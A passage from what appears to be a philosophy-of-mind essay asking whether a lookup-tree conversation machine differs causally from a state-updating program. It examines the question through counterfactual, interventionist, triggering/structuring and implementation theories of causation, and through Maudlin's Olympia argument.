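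Lewis also counts C as a cause of E if a chain of influence connects them, even when C does not influence E directly. In the tree, the first report determines whether the marker goes to R or D, which determines whether the second report, of rain, takes it to RR or DR. Being on RR rather than on some other node, such as RD, influences the answer to "umbrella?". Each step is a case of influence, so the first report counts as a cause of the "yes". In the program, no such chain runs through the memory cell, because after the second report the cell holds wet whatever it held before. Lewis calls it funnelling when many alterations of a cause lead to the same result, as they do here.

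On Lewis's theory, the tree-searcher has more causal connections between its earlier and later states than the program does, because the marker's position preserves differences that no longer affect what the machine says. Lewis accepted that some causes make no difference to the outcome. If Black's move provokes the countermove that wins the conflict for Red, he counts Black's move as a cause of Red's victory, even if Red would have won anyway. He thought historians reason this way when they trace a chain of events. Someone who disagrees with Lewis can still accept that the marker's position is a cause of what the machine does next. The objection cannot be that the machine's successive states have no causal connection.

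### Rewriting a node

Another family of theories connects causation with manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a version by Peter Menzies and Huw Price (1993) that relies on free action. It also explains why many philosophers prefer to rely on interventions, as James Woodward does in his 2003 theory. An intervention changes one factor in a way that can affect a second factor only through the first. It need not be a human action. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y.

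This lets us separate the marker's effect from that of the input that moved it. Suppose someone types "it's raining" and we then move the marker to D by hand. The machine will now answer "umbrella?" with "no", even though the only report was of rain. The marker's position therefore affects the answer independently of the earlier input. Resetting the program's memory cell from wet to dry has the same result.

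Now suppose the marker is still on R, and we change the reply to "umbrella?" there from "yes" to "no". If someone asks about the umbrella, the machine will say "no". The marker will then move to RU, where the reply is still "yes", so the machine will contradict itself if asked again. Rewriting R's replies changes what the machine says while R is active but leaves every later node as it was. We can call this the rewriting test. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson are also right that the same holds for a complete row of the tree. If we rewrote the replies at all three second-turn nodes, the nine third-turn nodes would stay the same.

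The equivalent change has a much wider effect in the program. If we change "yes" to "no" in the wet row, the program will output "no" in response to "umbrella?" whenever the last report was of rain. To get the same behaviour from the three-turn tree, we would have to change five entries, at R, RR, RU, DR and UR.

| Change made after "it's raining" | Effect on the tree-searcher | Effect on the program |
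|---|---|---|
| Move the marker from R to D, or reset the cell from wet to dry | It answers "umbrella?" with "no" until the next report of rain | The same |
| Change "yes" to "no" at R, or in the wet row | It gives the new answer only while R is active | It gives the new answer whenever the last report was of rain |
| Send "it's dry" at R to RR instead of RD, or replace "set to dry" in the wet row with "stay wet" | It disregards a report of dry weather only when that report comes straight after an opening report of rain | Once it has received a report of rain, it disregards every report of dry weather |

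As the last row shows, changing a link changes which profile the machine will use next, but it does not put a new reply into any node.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson conclude in their summary that the profile controlling the machine at one time does not cause the profile controlling it later. The results also show that this claim is ambiguous, because we can change the replies a tree-searcher is currently disposed to give either by rewriting the active node or by moving the marker. The objection is right that rewriting the node's replies cannot change which replies the machine is disposed to give later, but moving the marker can. In the program, both rewriting the current row and resetting the cell can change later dispositions.

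A similar ambiguity arises in computer science. In *Demystifying Dependence*, James Koppel and Daniel Jackson observe that programmers constantly talk about one part of a program depending on another without a precise definition of dependence. Their definition, based on Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causation, requires us to specify which property we are interested in. For example, whether the machine ever reaches RD depends on R's links, but what it would output there doesn't depend on anything at R.

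Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's discussion of chess includes a large-scale version of the rewriting test. They point out that changing one rule can make an entire chess tree useless. To prepare for such changes, the experts would have to add boxes throughout the tree for the moves possible under each new rule, with a best reply to each. A player who understands chess could learn a new rule once and take account of it in every position.

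### The subtree

When the conversation begins, the subtree below the marker is the whole tree of 13 nodes. A report of rain reduces it to the four nodes that begin at R, and a report of dry weather then reduces it to RD alone. If the machine's state is its current subtree, the later state is part of the earlier one. We would not normally say that a whole causes one of its parts, and Lewis's definition of influence applies only to distinct events.

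The earlier state still has some causal influence on later ones, but only because the chip keeps its contents. If we had changed RD's "no" while the marker was on R, the machine would have given a different answer later. The words on a printed page depend on the past in the same way, and it would be strange if this were the dependence that thought requires.

The subtree reading also helps the machine's defenders because a subtree settles how the machine would respond to every possible continuation of the conversation within its limit. From R, the machine would respond to any two further inputs exactly as the program would with its cell at wet. Someone who thinks of beliefs as long-range dispositions can therefore say that the report of rain gives the machine and the program the same disposition. A functionalist who disagrees has to point to a difference in how they produce their replies,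 such as the one the rewriting test reveals.

### Continuous processes

Some philosophers think that causation requires not just dependence but a physical process that transfers a quantity, such as energy, from the cause to the effect. This view seems at first to favour the objection. In a real chip, an electrical process would lead from the marker's position at R, through R's link, to its position at RD. No such process leads from the replies at R to the replies at RD. The history of the word "no" at RD, for example, would include only earlier stages of the same part of the chip, back to the person who put the word there.

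But the program has the same feature, because the history of the word "no" in its dry row doesn't pass through the wet row either. Requiring a physical process therefore gives us no reason to treat the tree's nodes differently from the program's rows.

The requirement that a cause transfer energy also fits computers badly. Suppose the program represents blank by leaving its memory cell uncharged. Its answer "I don't know" depends on the absence of a charge, and an absence has no energy to transfer. Lewis accepts that absences can be causes, as when a lack of food causes hunger, although he doesn't think that absences are things. The book chapter *Theories of the mind and theories of causation* identifies a conflict between the transfer view and the view that counterfactual dependence is sufficient for causation, and favors the counterfactual view. Functionalists have a particular reason to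 favor it too. If causation required a transfer, whether one state caused another could depend on whether an engineer stored a value as a charge or as the absence of one, and functionalists do not think that such details of construction matter to the mind.

### Altered memory and reused mechanisms

These tests help separate two kinds of dependence that Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson discuss together. The first is memory, where events during the conversation change something in the machine and that change affects its later replies. The second is the reuse of a mechanism, where whatever produced the earlier replies persists and produces the later ones too.

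A sundial has reuse without memory. If someone bends its pointer on Monday, it will give the wrong time on Tuesday, but the hours it has already shown don't affect the hours it will show next. The state-updating program has both memory and reuse, since it overwrites its memory cell and uses the same nine entries repeatedly. The tree-searcher has memory, because its marker's position depends on everything typed so far, but it never returns to a node, so it uses each node for at most one reply.

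The machine does reuse its search mechanism, which at every turn must read the input, find it in the active node's list, type out the reply and move the marker. If a fault made this mechanism treat "it's raining" as "it's dry" and the reverse, the machine would give wrong answers about the umbrella after either report, throughout the conversation. As with the sundial's pointer, the mechanism's condition early on affects how well the machine works later. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's claim that the machine lacks this kind of dependence is therefore too strong if we count the search mechanism as part of the state that governs the machine's replies.

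We should probably count the search mechanism, since the tree would produce no replies without it. But the mechanism contains nothing about rain or umbrellas, and it could also run a chess tree or the conversations of Block's Aunt Bertha. It gives the machine a lasting ability to follow a table, much as someone who copies experts' chess moves shows an ability to follow instructions. The connection between rain and umbrellas is repeated across many nodes, and the machine never uses the same node twice.

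In the program, the same row connects rain with the answer "yes" every time. This difference is real, but it is not obvious that it matters to having a mind, since even a sundial has the dependence that the tree-searcher mostly lacks. The examples that make the causal requirement attractive, such as a conclusion that depends on its premises, seem to involve something more like memory, which the tree-searcher has.

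Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson therefore need a reason to think that a mind must reuse its mechanisms. They could say that understanding something is a general ability, which a person applies on many occasions, and that a huge collection of single-use replies is not such an ability even if the replies all agree. I find nothing in the tests above to rule this out, but it is a claim about generality, which goes beyond the original complaint that early states do not cause later ones in the right way.

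### Triggering and structuring causes

Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes to explain how our reasons can affect our behaviour when events in the nervous system already explain our movements. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, uses the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are its structuring causes, because they explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor instead of doing something else.

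Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, explains the distinction between triggering and structuring causes with a thermostat. A drop in temperature below 68 degrees Fahrenheit triggers the thermostat to turn on the heater. The installer's actions explain why it turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. Ludwig adds that a structuring cause is also a triggering cause of something else. The installer's actions triggered the thermostat's connection to the heater, and they count as a structuring cause only in relation to the later effect.

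The same is true of the report of rain. It triggers the marker's move from Start to R, but it is a structuring cause of a later answer, because it helps to explain why typing "umbrella?" produces "yes" rather than "no". In the program, the report likewise triggers the cell's change to wet and is a structuring cause of the later answer. The programmers' work is also a structuring cause in both machines.

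Each input to the tree-searcher can change how it will respond to the next one, so its past does more than trigger its later states. An objector can claim at most that nothing in the conversation structured the contents of any node, since the programmers did that in advance.

On Dretske's own theory of belief, that would be a serious defect. He holds that an internal state becomes a belief when it comes to control behaviour because of what it indicates about the world. For example, a creature might have an internal state that occurs only when rain is near, and learn to take shelter when it occurs. Nothing in the lookup tree or the weather program comes to control behaviour in this way, so Dretske's theory doesn't support the idea that the program's states are better candidates for belief than the tree's.

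Ludwig also raises a doubt about the theory. If you became convinced that someone, perhaps even you, had existed for only five minutes, you would still explain this person's actions by giving his reasons, although he has no history of learning. If Ludwig is right, a creature can have beliefs even though nothing in its past has shaped its responses. The fact that the tree's entries have been there since its creation would then not show that it has no beliefs. A critic would have to find the fault in what happens inside the machine as it runs.

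### Program explanation

Frank Jackson's account of causal relevance is also surprisingly favourable to the machine. He and Philip Pettit asked how a general property can be relevant to an effect when a more specific property produces the effect. For example, when someone heats water in a sealed flask until the glass cracks, a particular molecule strikes the glass and starts the crack. The temperature of the water is still relevant, because at that temperature some molecule was bound to start a crack. Jackson and Pettit call an explanation that cites the temperature a "program explanation". The general property ensures that some lower-level cause is present, somewhat as a computer program ensures that the right events happen in the hardware.

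Let us say that the tree-searcher is in a rain state whenever its marker is on one of the five nodes with the same profile as the program's state wet. Being in a rain state ensures that the active node, whichever it is, has "yes" beside "umbrella?", so being in that state is relevant to the answer in Jackson and Pettit's sense.

The earlier rain state may also be relevant to the machine's later states. If the machine is at R and someone types "umbrella?", the marker moves to RU, which is also a rain state. The same would happen at every rain-state node in a longer tree built on the same plan, as long as the conversation had not ended. The earlier rain state, together with the question, would ensure a later rain state. This looks like the connection between earlier and later profiles that is missing according to the objection.

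Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson could reply with the rewriting test. If we change the "yes" at R to "no", R is no longer a rain state, but RU still is. The pattern holds across the tree because someone filled in the nodes consistently, and R's replies do nothing to maintain it. In the program, a single entry, "stay wet", maintains the pattern every time. So they could accept that the earlier rain state is relevant to the later one but say it is relevant in the wrong way. They would then need to explain why the source of the pattern matters, since Jackson and Pettit's account requires only that the general property ensure a suitable cause.

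Some critics deny that program explanations show causal relevance, because ensuring that a cause is present is different from being a cause. If they are right, this argument for the machine fails, but functionalists can still choose what to identify beliefs with. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson say that functionalists can give mental states the causal roles we expect only by identifying them with the states that fill those roles, rather than with the higher-level condition of having something that fills them. If we treat the weather machines as having beliefs, then on this view the program's belief that it is raining would be one condition of its memory cell, lasting until the next report of dry weather. The tree-searcher's belief would be its marker's being on R at one turn and on RU at the next. This change of state from turn to turn is the lack of reuse under another description, and functionalists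 usually allow different states to fill the same role.

### The string-searcher

The string-searcher has no marker, so the earlier conversation affects its later replies through its transcript. When someone types "it's raining", the machine adds a line that did not exist before the conversation began. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's claim that only the active node varies is therefore false of this machine.

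The transcript passes each of the causal tests. If the first line had been "it's dry", or if we had changed it to that by hand before the question arrived, the machine would have answered "umbrella?" with "no". A continuous physical process also connects the two turns, since the record made at the first persists until the machine reads it at the second. The transcript also records whether and how often each question has come up before, and the answers given by Tex's rulebook in the Chinese room have to depend on this.

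The stored strings are much like the tree's nodes, because nothing in the transcript changes them. Rewriting them takes even more work. To match the program's single change from "yes" to "no", we would have to alter seven of the 81 stored replies, three for the second turn and four for the third.

An incomplete alteration could leave Block's machine without a reply, because the machine matches its own earlier replies as well as the interrogator's remarks. Three strings begin with a report of rain followed by "umbrella?", and they differ only in the third exchange. Suppose we change the second reply to "no" only in the string where the interrogator asks "umbrella?" again. After a report of rain and then "umbrella?", the machine picks one of the three strings at random, so it will sometimes reply "no". Only the altered string will then match the transcript, so the machine will have no reply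 unless the next input is "umbrella?".

Here an earlier reply affects what the machine can say later by excluding strings that would otherwise have fitted. This never happens in the tree. If the next input is "umbrella?", the machine will answer "yes", because that is the third reply in the altered string and the earlier "no" has not changed it.

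## The reply that every program's rules are fixed in advance

Conversation doesn't change the state-updating weather program's stored replies either. When someone tells it "it's dry", its memory cell changes from wet to dry, and it will then answer "umbrella?" with "no". But "no" was in the dry row before the conversation began, so neither the report nor the earlier state put it there. If we wrote the program's table on paper and placed a marker on the current row, an input could move the marker but couldn't change what was written.

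This is the basis of the parity reply to Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson. Step 4 of their argument says that an earlier state does not cause a later one in the right way if it merely affects which of several existing states becomes active. If that disqualifies the lookup tree, it seems to disqualify every computer, since programmers write a computer's instructions before it runs. It may also disqualify people. Suppose a brain has a finite number of total states, and each state, together with the input, determines the next. A machine table then describes the brain completely. The table lists both Monday's state and Tuesday's, and whatever happens in between affects only which entry applies. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson cannot accept this result, because they believe that people think and that a suitably organised machine could.

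### Stored states and possible states

For the brain, they can repeat their answer about determinism, that Tuesday's state does not exist until Tuesday. A machine table that describes a brain is not part of the brain, whereas node RD is a physical part of the chip even while the marker is on R.

This answer works less well for computers. The dry row of the weather program is a physical part of the computer's memory while the cell still holds wet. An engineer could build the same rules into the wiring, so that the machine contained no list of entries, but functionalists do not think having a mind could depend on that choice. Besides, an engineer could build a lookup tree out of wiring, with a branching circuit in place of the list of nodes and an electrical pulse in place of the marker.

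The answer also depends on using "state" in two senses. If the tree's states are its nodes, its later states exist in advance, but so do the program's rows. If its states are total states, like the brain's, then the later state is the marker being on RD. That state does not exist until the marker gets there, and the marker being on R helps cause it. The tree contrasts with the brain only if we compare the tree's nodes with the brain's total states.

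The rewriting test still distinguishes the tree from the program. The parity reply undermines only the complaint that the later states were there already.

### Programs that rewrite their own rules

Some programs change their own instructions as they run, so the comparison may seem not to apply to them. Suppose we let the weather program accept a fourth input, "say 'certainly' for 'yes'". It answers "noted" and replaces "yes" with "certainly" in its wet row. That input has put a reply into the program that was not there before. This looks like the dependence that Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson find missing in the lookup tree, where both words would have been in place from the start.

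But we can describe the new program with a table that never changes if we count the wording of the wet row as part of the machine's total state. The memory cell has three possible values and the row has two possible wordings, so the machine has 3 × 2 = 6 total states. With four inputs, its machine table has 24 entries, which cover everything the program will ever do, including rewriting the row.

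The same holds for self-rewriting programs in general, provided their memory is finite. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, describes a Turing machine, a device that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Its machine table determines how its internal state and the tape will change, given any starting state and input. A program written on the tape may rewrite itself completely while the table stays the same. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, adds that every finite machine whose state has several parts can be simulated by an automaton with undivided states.

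Another engineer could get the same behaviour by adding a second memory cell that records which word to use. The first machine rewrites a rule and the second sets a memory cell, but both have the same six total states and 24 entries. It would be strange if only the first could think. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson may still be right that learning alters the learner in a way that no conversation alters the tree. But to say so, they have to talk about a machine's parts and how they change, because in a description that mentions only total states, the self-rewriting program just moves from one state to another.

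### Mapping the tree onto an automaton

A lookup tree also resembles the person it copies more closely than described so far in the parity reply. If Jones is a finite automaton, the tree that copies him goes through the transitions in his own machine table.

Let *s*₀ be Jones's starting state. When he is in state *s* and receives input *i*, his next state is δ(*s*, *i*) and his output is λ(*s*, *i*). Let *h* be a history, the series of inputs he has received so far, and let *hi* be *h* followed by input *i*. The tree has one node for each history up to its time limit. At the node for *h*, the entry for input *i* gives the output Jones would produce, and its link sends the marker to the node for *hi*.

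Now we pair each node with a state of Jones. The rule *f* takes the node for *h* to the state that Jones would be in after *h*. Two things follow:

- *f*(Start) = *s*₀, because before any input Jones is in his starting state;
- *f*(*hi*) = δ(*f*(*h*), *i*), because the last input takes Jones from the state he was in after *h* to the state his table gives for that input.

Suppose the marker is on a node paired with state *s*, and the tree-searcher receives input *i*. The marker moves to a node paired with δ(*s*, *i*), the state Jones would go into. The machine's output is λ(*s*, *i*), because the people who filled in the tree wrote down what Jones would do. Since this holds at every node before the last row, the machine's states and outputs correspond to Jones's whatever inputs it receives. Its makers don't need to know anything about Jones's inner states. They only have to get his outputs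 right, and the pairing then exists whether or not anyone works it out.

We can check this on the weather machines by substituting the state-updating program for Jones. The rule pairs each node with the program state that has the same profile, so three nodes are paired with blank, five with wet and five with dry. The next table shows where the marker moves from each of the first four nodes on each input, with the paired state in brackets.

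| Node | "it's raining" | "it's dry" | "umbrella?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (blank) | R (wet) | D (dry) | U (blank) |
| R (wet) | RR (wet) | RD (dry) | RU (wet) |
| D (dry) | DR (wet) | DD (dry) | DU (dry) |
| U (blank) | UR (wet) | UD (dry) | UU (blank) |

All twelve moves and all 39 replies agree with the program's machine table. From a wet node, for example, a report of dry weather always leads to a dry node, and the other two inputs lead to wet nodes. The only differences are in the last nine nodes, whose 27 entries have "stop" where the program's table gives a next state.

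The pairing works in one direction only. The tree goes through the program's states, but the program's memory cell is in the same condition after one report of rain as after two, so nothing in the program corresponds to the difference between R and RR.

### What it takes to implement a machine table

The proof shows that we can pair the tree's states with Jones's, but we can do the same with the states of a bucket of water. Chalmers gives stricter conditions for a physical system to implement an automaton, which he developed in answer to Putnam, who argued in 1988 that even a rock implements every finite automaton without inputs. Suppose such an automaton alternates between states A and B. According to Putnam, an ordinary object is never in exactly the same physical condition twice. We can therefore divide seven minutes of a rock's history into seven stages and count the rock as being in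 A during the odd-numbered stages and in B during the others. The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the automaton should.

Chalmers objects that this pairing only fits what happened to the rock on one occasion. If its surroundings had been slightly different, the rock might have gone into some other condition altogether. And if the automaton also had states C and D, which did not come up during the seven minutes, nothing about the rock would correspond to them. For an automaton with inputs and outputs, he requires two things:

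- A mapping takes the system's physical states onto the automaton's states, leaving none of them out, and takes the system's inputs and outputs to the automaton's.
- For every entry in the machine table, if the system were in a state that maps to the entry's state and received an input that maps to its input, this would cause the system to go into a state that maps to the listed next state and to produce an output that maps to the listed output.

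The second condition covers entries that the system never uses. It must also hold however the system reached the state. Block had a similar requirement about what would have happened given other inputs, but Chalmers makes it more precise.

The weather tree meets the first condition, since each of the program's three states has at least three nodes. Chalmers does not reject groupings that may seem like a cheat, such as counting five scattered nodes as a single state, because he doubts that any objective line between natural and unnatural states could rule them out. A tree for Jones might lack a node for some state that no sequence of inputs would lead him into. Chalmers shows how to fill such gaps with a "dial", his term for any part that stays in whatever position someone puts it. One position would select the ordinary tree, and each of the others would select a tree that starts from a different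 missing state.

On the second condition, suppose the conversation goes "it's raining", "it's dry", "umbrella?". Nobody asked about the umbrella while the marker was on R. If someone had, the machine would have answered "yes" and gone to RU, another wet node. If we had put the marker on D by hand, the machine would have behaved as the program does when its cell is set to dry. Both of these count as causation under the tests of counterfactual dependence and intervention.

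The condition fails at the tree's outer edge. R and RR both map to wet, but a report of dry weather moves the marker from R to a dry node and stops the machine at RR. Chalmers says that whether a finite tree implements the automaton depends on whether we excuse such failures, and he asks whether a human being with a finite lifetime is any better off. Unlike the weather tree, Jones never lacks a transition that his machine table lists, provided the table is complete and so includes his death as a state. But the same could be true of a tree that covered his whole life. If every sequence of inputs would lead to Jones's death within the tree's 150 years, we could map the machine's stopped state to his being dead, and no transition would be missing.

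Chalmers proves a more general result about systems with an "input memory", a part that goes into a different state for every possible series of inputs. Any system with an input memory and a dial implements every automaton with the same input-output dependencies. In his example, one machine outputs zero whatever it receives, and another takes a number, calculates at length whether it is prime, and then outputs zero in either case. If we add an input memory and a dial to the first machine, it meets the conditions for implementing the second, although it never calculates anything. The position of the marker in a lookup tree is an input memory, and Chalmers notes that his result may mean that a giant lookup table implements every automaton.

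He considered excluding such cases with a condition of causal relevance, since the machine that always outputs zero makes no use of its record of inputs. He was not sure this would work, because the other machine's calculations make no difference to its output either. The condition would probably not exclude the lookup tree anyway, because the machine reads every reply from the node where the marker is, so the marker's position affects its output.

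### Whether unused entries can matter

Under Chalmers's conditions, the entries that a machine never consults matter as much as the ones it does. In the conversation about rain, dry weather and the umbrella, the tree-searcher consults three of its 39 entries and the program consults three of its nine. The share of the tree's entries that the machine consults shrinks quickly as the conversation gets longer. A tree for ten turns would have 88,572 entries, and the machine would use ten of them. Yet if we removed the others, the machine would no longer meet the conditions for implementing the program's table. Several philosophers have found it hard to believe that a mind could depend on parts that do nothing.

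Maudlin built an argument on this doubt. He directed it at the view that a system is conscious because of the computation it performs, and he argued that three claims are inconsistent:

- any machine that runs a certain program on a certain tape will, while it does so, have a certain experience, such as a toothache;
- nothing can have the experience unless it is performing some non-trivial computation;
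- a system's experience at a time depends only on the physical activity going on in it at that time.

Maudlin imagines a machine called Klara that runs the right program. Her tape is a row of water troughs, each either full or empty. He rearranges the troughs in the order Klara visits them during one particular run. Where she visits a trough twice, he puts a second trough in the later position and joins the two with a pipe. He then builds a much simpler machine, an arm that travels along the row and fills or empties each trough as Klara would have done. The arm moves the same way whatever is in the troughs, so the machine performs no real computation and, by the second claim, has no toothache.

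Next, Maudlin adds a float to each trough and connects it by a chain to a copy of Klara, which a block of wood holds motionless in the state she would be in at that point. If a trough's contents differ from those on the original run, its float moves, the chain pulls out the block, and that copy of Klara takes over from the arm. The whole machine, which he calls Olympia, would now handle any tape correctly, so it is running the program and, by the first claim, has a toothache. But on the original tape no float moves and every copy of Klara stays still, so the physical activity is the same as when the arm worked alone. By the third claim, Olympia should have a toothache only if the arm does.

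Very small changes raise the same problem. Suppose someone hangs a second piece of metal between the gears of each copy, where it touches nothing. The copies would now jam if they were released, so Olympia no longer runs the program and should lose her toothache, although nothing that happens in her has changed. The same follows if the chains slowly rust until they would break when pulled. Maudlin uses a pinball table to answer the objection that a change in what a system would do is itself a change in its physical activity. Removing pins that the ball never comes near changes where the ball would have gone after a different launch, but not what happens on this one.

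Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues for a similar conclusion by deleting unused parts of a program. He imagines a robot that repeatedly reports the colour of a red square fixed in front of its camera. Since the input never varies, the program never takes certain branches. Bishop deletes these branches one at a time until the robot can go through only one series of states. If unused branches matter to experience, then at some step, deleting a branch the robot was not using must change its experience of red. Bishop finds that implausible. He argues that the final robot has the same experience as the first, and that if it does, so does any open physical system. He takes this to refute functionalism.

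According to Bishop, Chalmers answers that the first robot is sensitive to its input and the last is not. Bishop replies that a fault between the first robot's camera and its image store could leave a permanent image of a red square in the store. The robot would then be insensitive to what is in front of it, but its program would receive the same data as before, so its experience should not change. Unlike the deletions, however, this fault leaves the program able to respond differently if something changed the image in the store. Chalmers makes the same point about people who are blind, deaf and paralysed, who still have internal states that would respond to stimulation of the optic nerve or the visual cortex. Bishop's reply shows that experience does not require sensitivity to the outside world, but leaves open whether it requires the inner program to be sensitive to changes in its data.

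Michael Antony raised the problem for a human brain in 1994, with an example that Bartlett takes up in *Against the necessity of functional roles for conscious experience*. The region of Sam's brain responsible for pain has become active, and a signal is on its way to the region that plans actions. Before the signal arrives, someone disables the planning region. If part of what makes a brain state pain is its tendency to cause plans for getting relief, then Sam's state no longer has that tendency. So functionalism seems to imply that Sam stops being in pain because of damage to a part of his brain that was not yet doing anything.

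A functionalist might say that the state keeps its role, much as a vase stays fragile inside thick wrapping. Antony answers that the temperature of a coffee cup would then have the role of pain too, since it would cause plans for relief if someone connected it to the right equipment. To avoid this, functionalists distinguish a state's core realizer, here the activity in the pain region, from its total realizer, which also includes the readiness of other regions to respond. On this view, the damage does end Sam's pain, because it destroys part of the total realizer. Bartlett thinks that Antony has only an opposing intuition here, and adds another argument. Sam's pain is making him grimace, and the planning region does not help produce the grimace. If the damage ended his pain, we would expect the grimace to change, yet it cannot change immediately. The functionalist has to say that a different,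 painless state starts causing the grimace, and that the same happens with many other experiences and their effects. Bartlett considers this a very bold empirical bet.

The distinction between core and total realizers fits the weather machines well. When the marker is on R, its position would be the core realizer of a belief that it is raining, and the total realizer would include the entries and nodes it could lead to. In the program, the core realizer would be the value of the cell, and the total realizer would include the rows. If disabling an unused part counted against one machine, it would also count against the other.

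These arguments are strongest when they concern experience. A toothache seems to be complete when it happens, whereas a belief that it is raining seems to consist partly in what someone would say or do if the question came up. If we delete the reply to "umbrella?" from node R, it is natural to say the machine has lost something like a belief, even if nobody was going to ask. Maudlin agrees that intelligence and understanding depend more on dispositions than experience does, but he doubts that this solves the problem. Olympia might solve a puzzle by the movement of the arm alone. She would then count as solving it intelligently if the extra pieces of metal were out of the gears and stupidly if they were in, although she would do exactly the same things both times.

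Judgements about such a case are less firm than Maudlin suggests. A pupil who has memorised the answer to a sum and a pupil who can work it out may write down the same number. Only the second understands it, partly because she could also have done the sum with other numbers. But the two pupils probably think differently as they answer, so the example does not show that an unused capacity can matter by itself.

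Several replies to Maudlin deny that Olympia computes in the right way. *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) argues that the input to a real computation must actively cause what the machine does, and that Olympia's input does not. The lookup tree meets this condition, because each remark makes the marker move as it does. According to *Olympia and Other O-Machines*, devices that merely reproduce a pre-programmed series of changes belong with Turing's O-machines, which can consult an outside source for answers they do not work out. Hardcastle's *Conscious Computations* accuses Maudlin of misunderstanding the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations. Klein's *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem* (2008) proposes that computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it, so extraneous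 structure is not required. On that theory, the unvisited branches might not help the lookup tree implement Jones's table, but the same question would arise about the program's unvisited rows.

Maudlin concludes that computationalism and functionalism diverge. A computationalist cares about the whole machine table, including the entries that are never used, while a functionalist who cares about causal roles looks at the causes that actually produce the behaviour. The motionless copies of Klara are not among those causes. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson could welcome this emphasis on causes, but it does not help them distinguish the tree from the program, because in the three-turn conversation each machine consults three entries and goes through a series of states in which one helps to cause the next.

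### The choice for functionalism stated in total states

In Putnam's early theory, Jones's mental states are simply the states in his machine table. If that theory is right and a tree that covers his life implements the table, then the tree has his mental states. A functionalist of this kind can accept that conclusion or hold that having a mind requires more than matching transitions.

Accepting it means agreeing with Pelczar that the lookup-table machine has a mind. It also removes most of what distinguished this form of functionalism from the input-output form. Putnam similarly concluded from his own argument that functionalism "would imply behaviorism". On Chalmers's qualified version of the result, any two people who behave alike in all possible circumstances would be mentally alike, as long as each carries a video camera to record inputs and a dial in his pocket. He also derives the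 reduction to behaviorism from the fact that automata with the same input-output dependencies all implement the same simpler automaton.

Accepting the conclusion raises a further problem. Block imagined Martians who reason by quite different methods from ours. If a Martian automaton behaved exactly as Jones does, Jones's tree would implement both their tables, since the same proof applies to each. The tree would then have the mental states of both, even where they differ, and nothing about it would make it a copy of one more than the other. An input-output functionalist does not face this problem, because he thinks that Jones and the Martian have the same mental states.

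Most functionalists will prefer to require more. Chalmers finds it troubling that even an infinite lookup table would be as conscious as a person, and he concludes that automata with undivided states are the wrong models of a mind. His alternative requires states with several parts that affect one another. He also mentions, but does not develop, a requirement that a single uniform mechanism underlie each transition in the table. The weather tree would fail that requirement because, after a report of rain, one link takes the marker from Start to a wet node and a separate link takes it from U to another wet node. In the program, a single entry in the blank row, "set to wet", covers both cases.

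Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson can add such requirements, because common-sense functionalism never identified beliefs with total states. But their objection describes the machine as having one active node at a time, and that node fully determines the next reply. If the program is described equally coarsely, with one active row at a time, the complaint that earlier states only select later ones also applies to the program.

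## The reply that a mind needs many interacting states

Functionalists can describe minds and machines in finer detail. For example, a woman believes that it is raining, wants to stay dry and sees her umbrella by the door. Together these states cause her to pick it up, though she could have been in any one of them without the others. A functionalist can require a thinker to have many such states at once, and require that they jointly cause later ones. The lookup tree seems to fail this requirement, because only the position of its marker ever changes.

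Block came close to stating the requirement in the paper that introduced the machine. He thought it plausible that intelligence consists in having beliefs, desires and other mental states that change in certain ways in response to one another and to the senses. He set this account aside because behaviourists would not want it. Gilbert Ryle, for example, held that a glass's brittleness is just the fact that it breaks easily, not a cause of its breaking. If beliefs are like brittleness, they cannot cause changes in one another.

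### Why a mental state is not a total state

Nine years earlier, in *What Psychological States are Not*, Block and Fodor (1972) had criticised the theory that each kind of mental state is a state in a creature's machine table. They pointed out that an automaton is in only one of these states at a time. The theory can therefore explain how one state leads to the next, but it cannot represent a creature whose behaviour also depends on what it is feeling and thinking at the same moment. They suggested that a better model would be a set of automata that run in parallel and communicate with one another.

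Block and Fodor knew that a mechanical procedure can turn any such set into a single automaton that does the same thing. They answered that the set and the single automaton cannot both be the best description of the creature. This matters for the lookup tree because the proof that a tree goes through Jones's states used a description of Jones as a single automaton. If that is not the best description of him, the tree may match him in the wrong respect.

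One way to keep the old theory is to say that a creature's current state is what it is thinking now, and the other states in its table are its standing beliefs. Block and Fodor reply that a machine can enter any state in its table, so every standing belief would also be something that could be going on at a particular moment. Someone who speaks French may be speaking it now, but we have no similar notion of being in the middle of believing something. The proposal also wrongly implies that the weather tree machine has a standing belief that it is raining when it has heard only that it is dry, because node R is in the chip throughout the conversation.

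Lewis's method avoids the problem because it allows a creature to be in many mental states at once. He compared the method to a detective's story about a murder. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill the victim, and describes what each did and how they dealt with one another. His listeners know X, Y and Z only by their roles in the story, and may then discover that Plum, Peacock and Mustard filled those roles. Similarly, beliefs, desires and sensations are whatever states fit everyday psychology's whole account of how they affect one another.

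However, the method does not require these states to be in different places. Logically, one state could even fill two of the roles, just as one person might turn out to be both Y and Z. Everyday psychology rules this out in most cases, because people can believe that it is raining without wanting to stay dry. But distinct states need not belong to different parts of a thing. A man can be tall without being heavy, yet his height and weight do not belong to separate parts of him. Similarly, the lookup tree might have many distinct states that all depend on where its marker is.

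### Ten facts and ten memory cells

To see what the requirement adds, suppose the weather machine can receive reports on ten independent matters, such as whether it is raining, whether the bakery is open and whether the train is late. Each matter has three inputs: a report that it is so, a report that it is not so, and a question about it. That makes 30 inputs. The latest report on each matter may have been positive or negative, or there may have been no report, so the machine needs to distinguish 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations.

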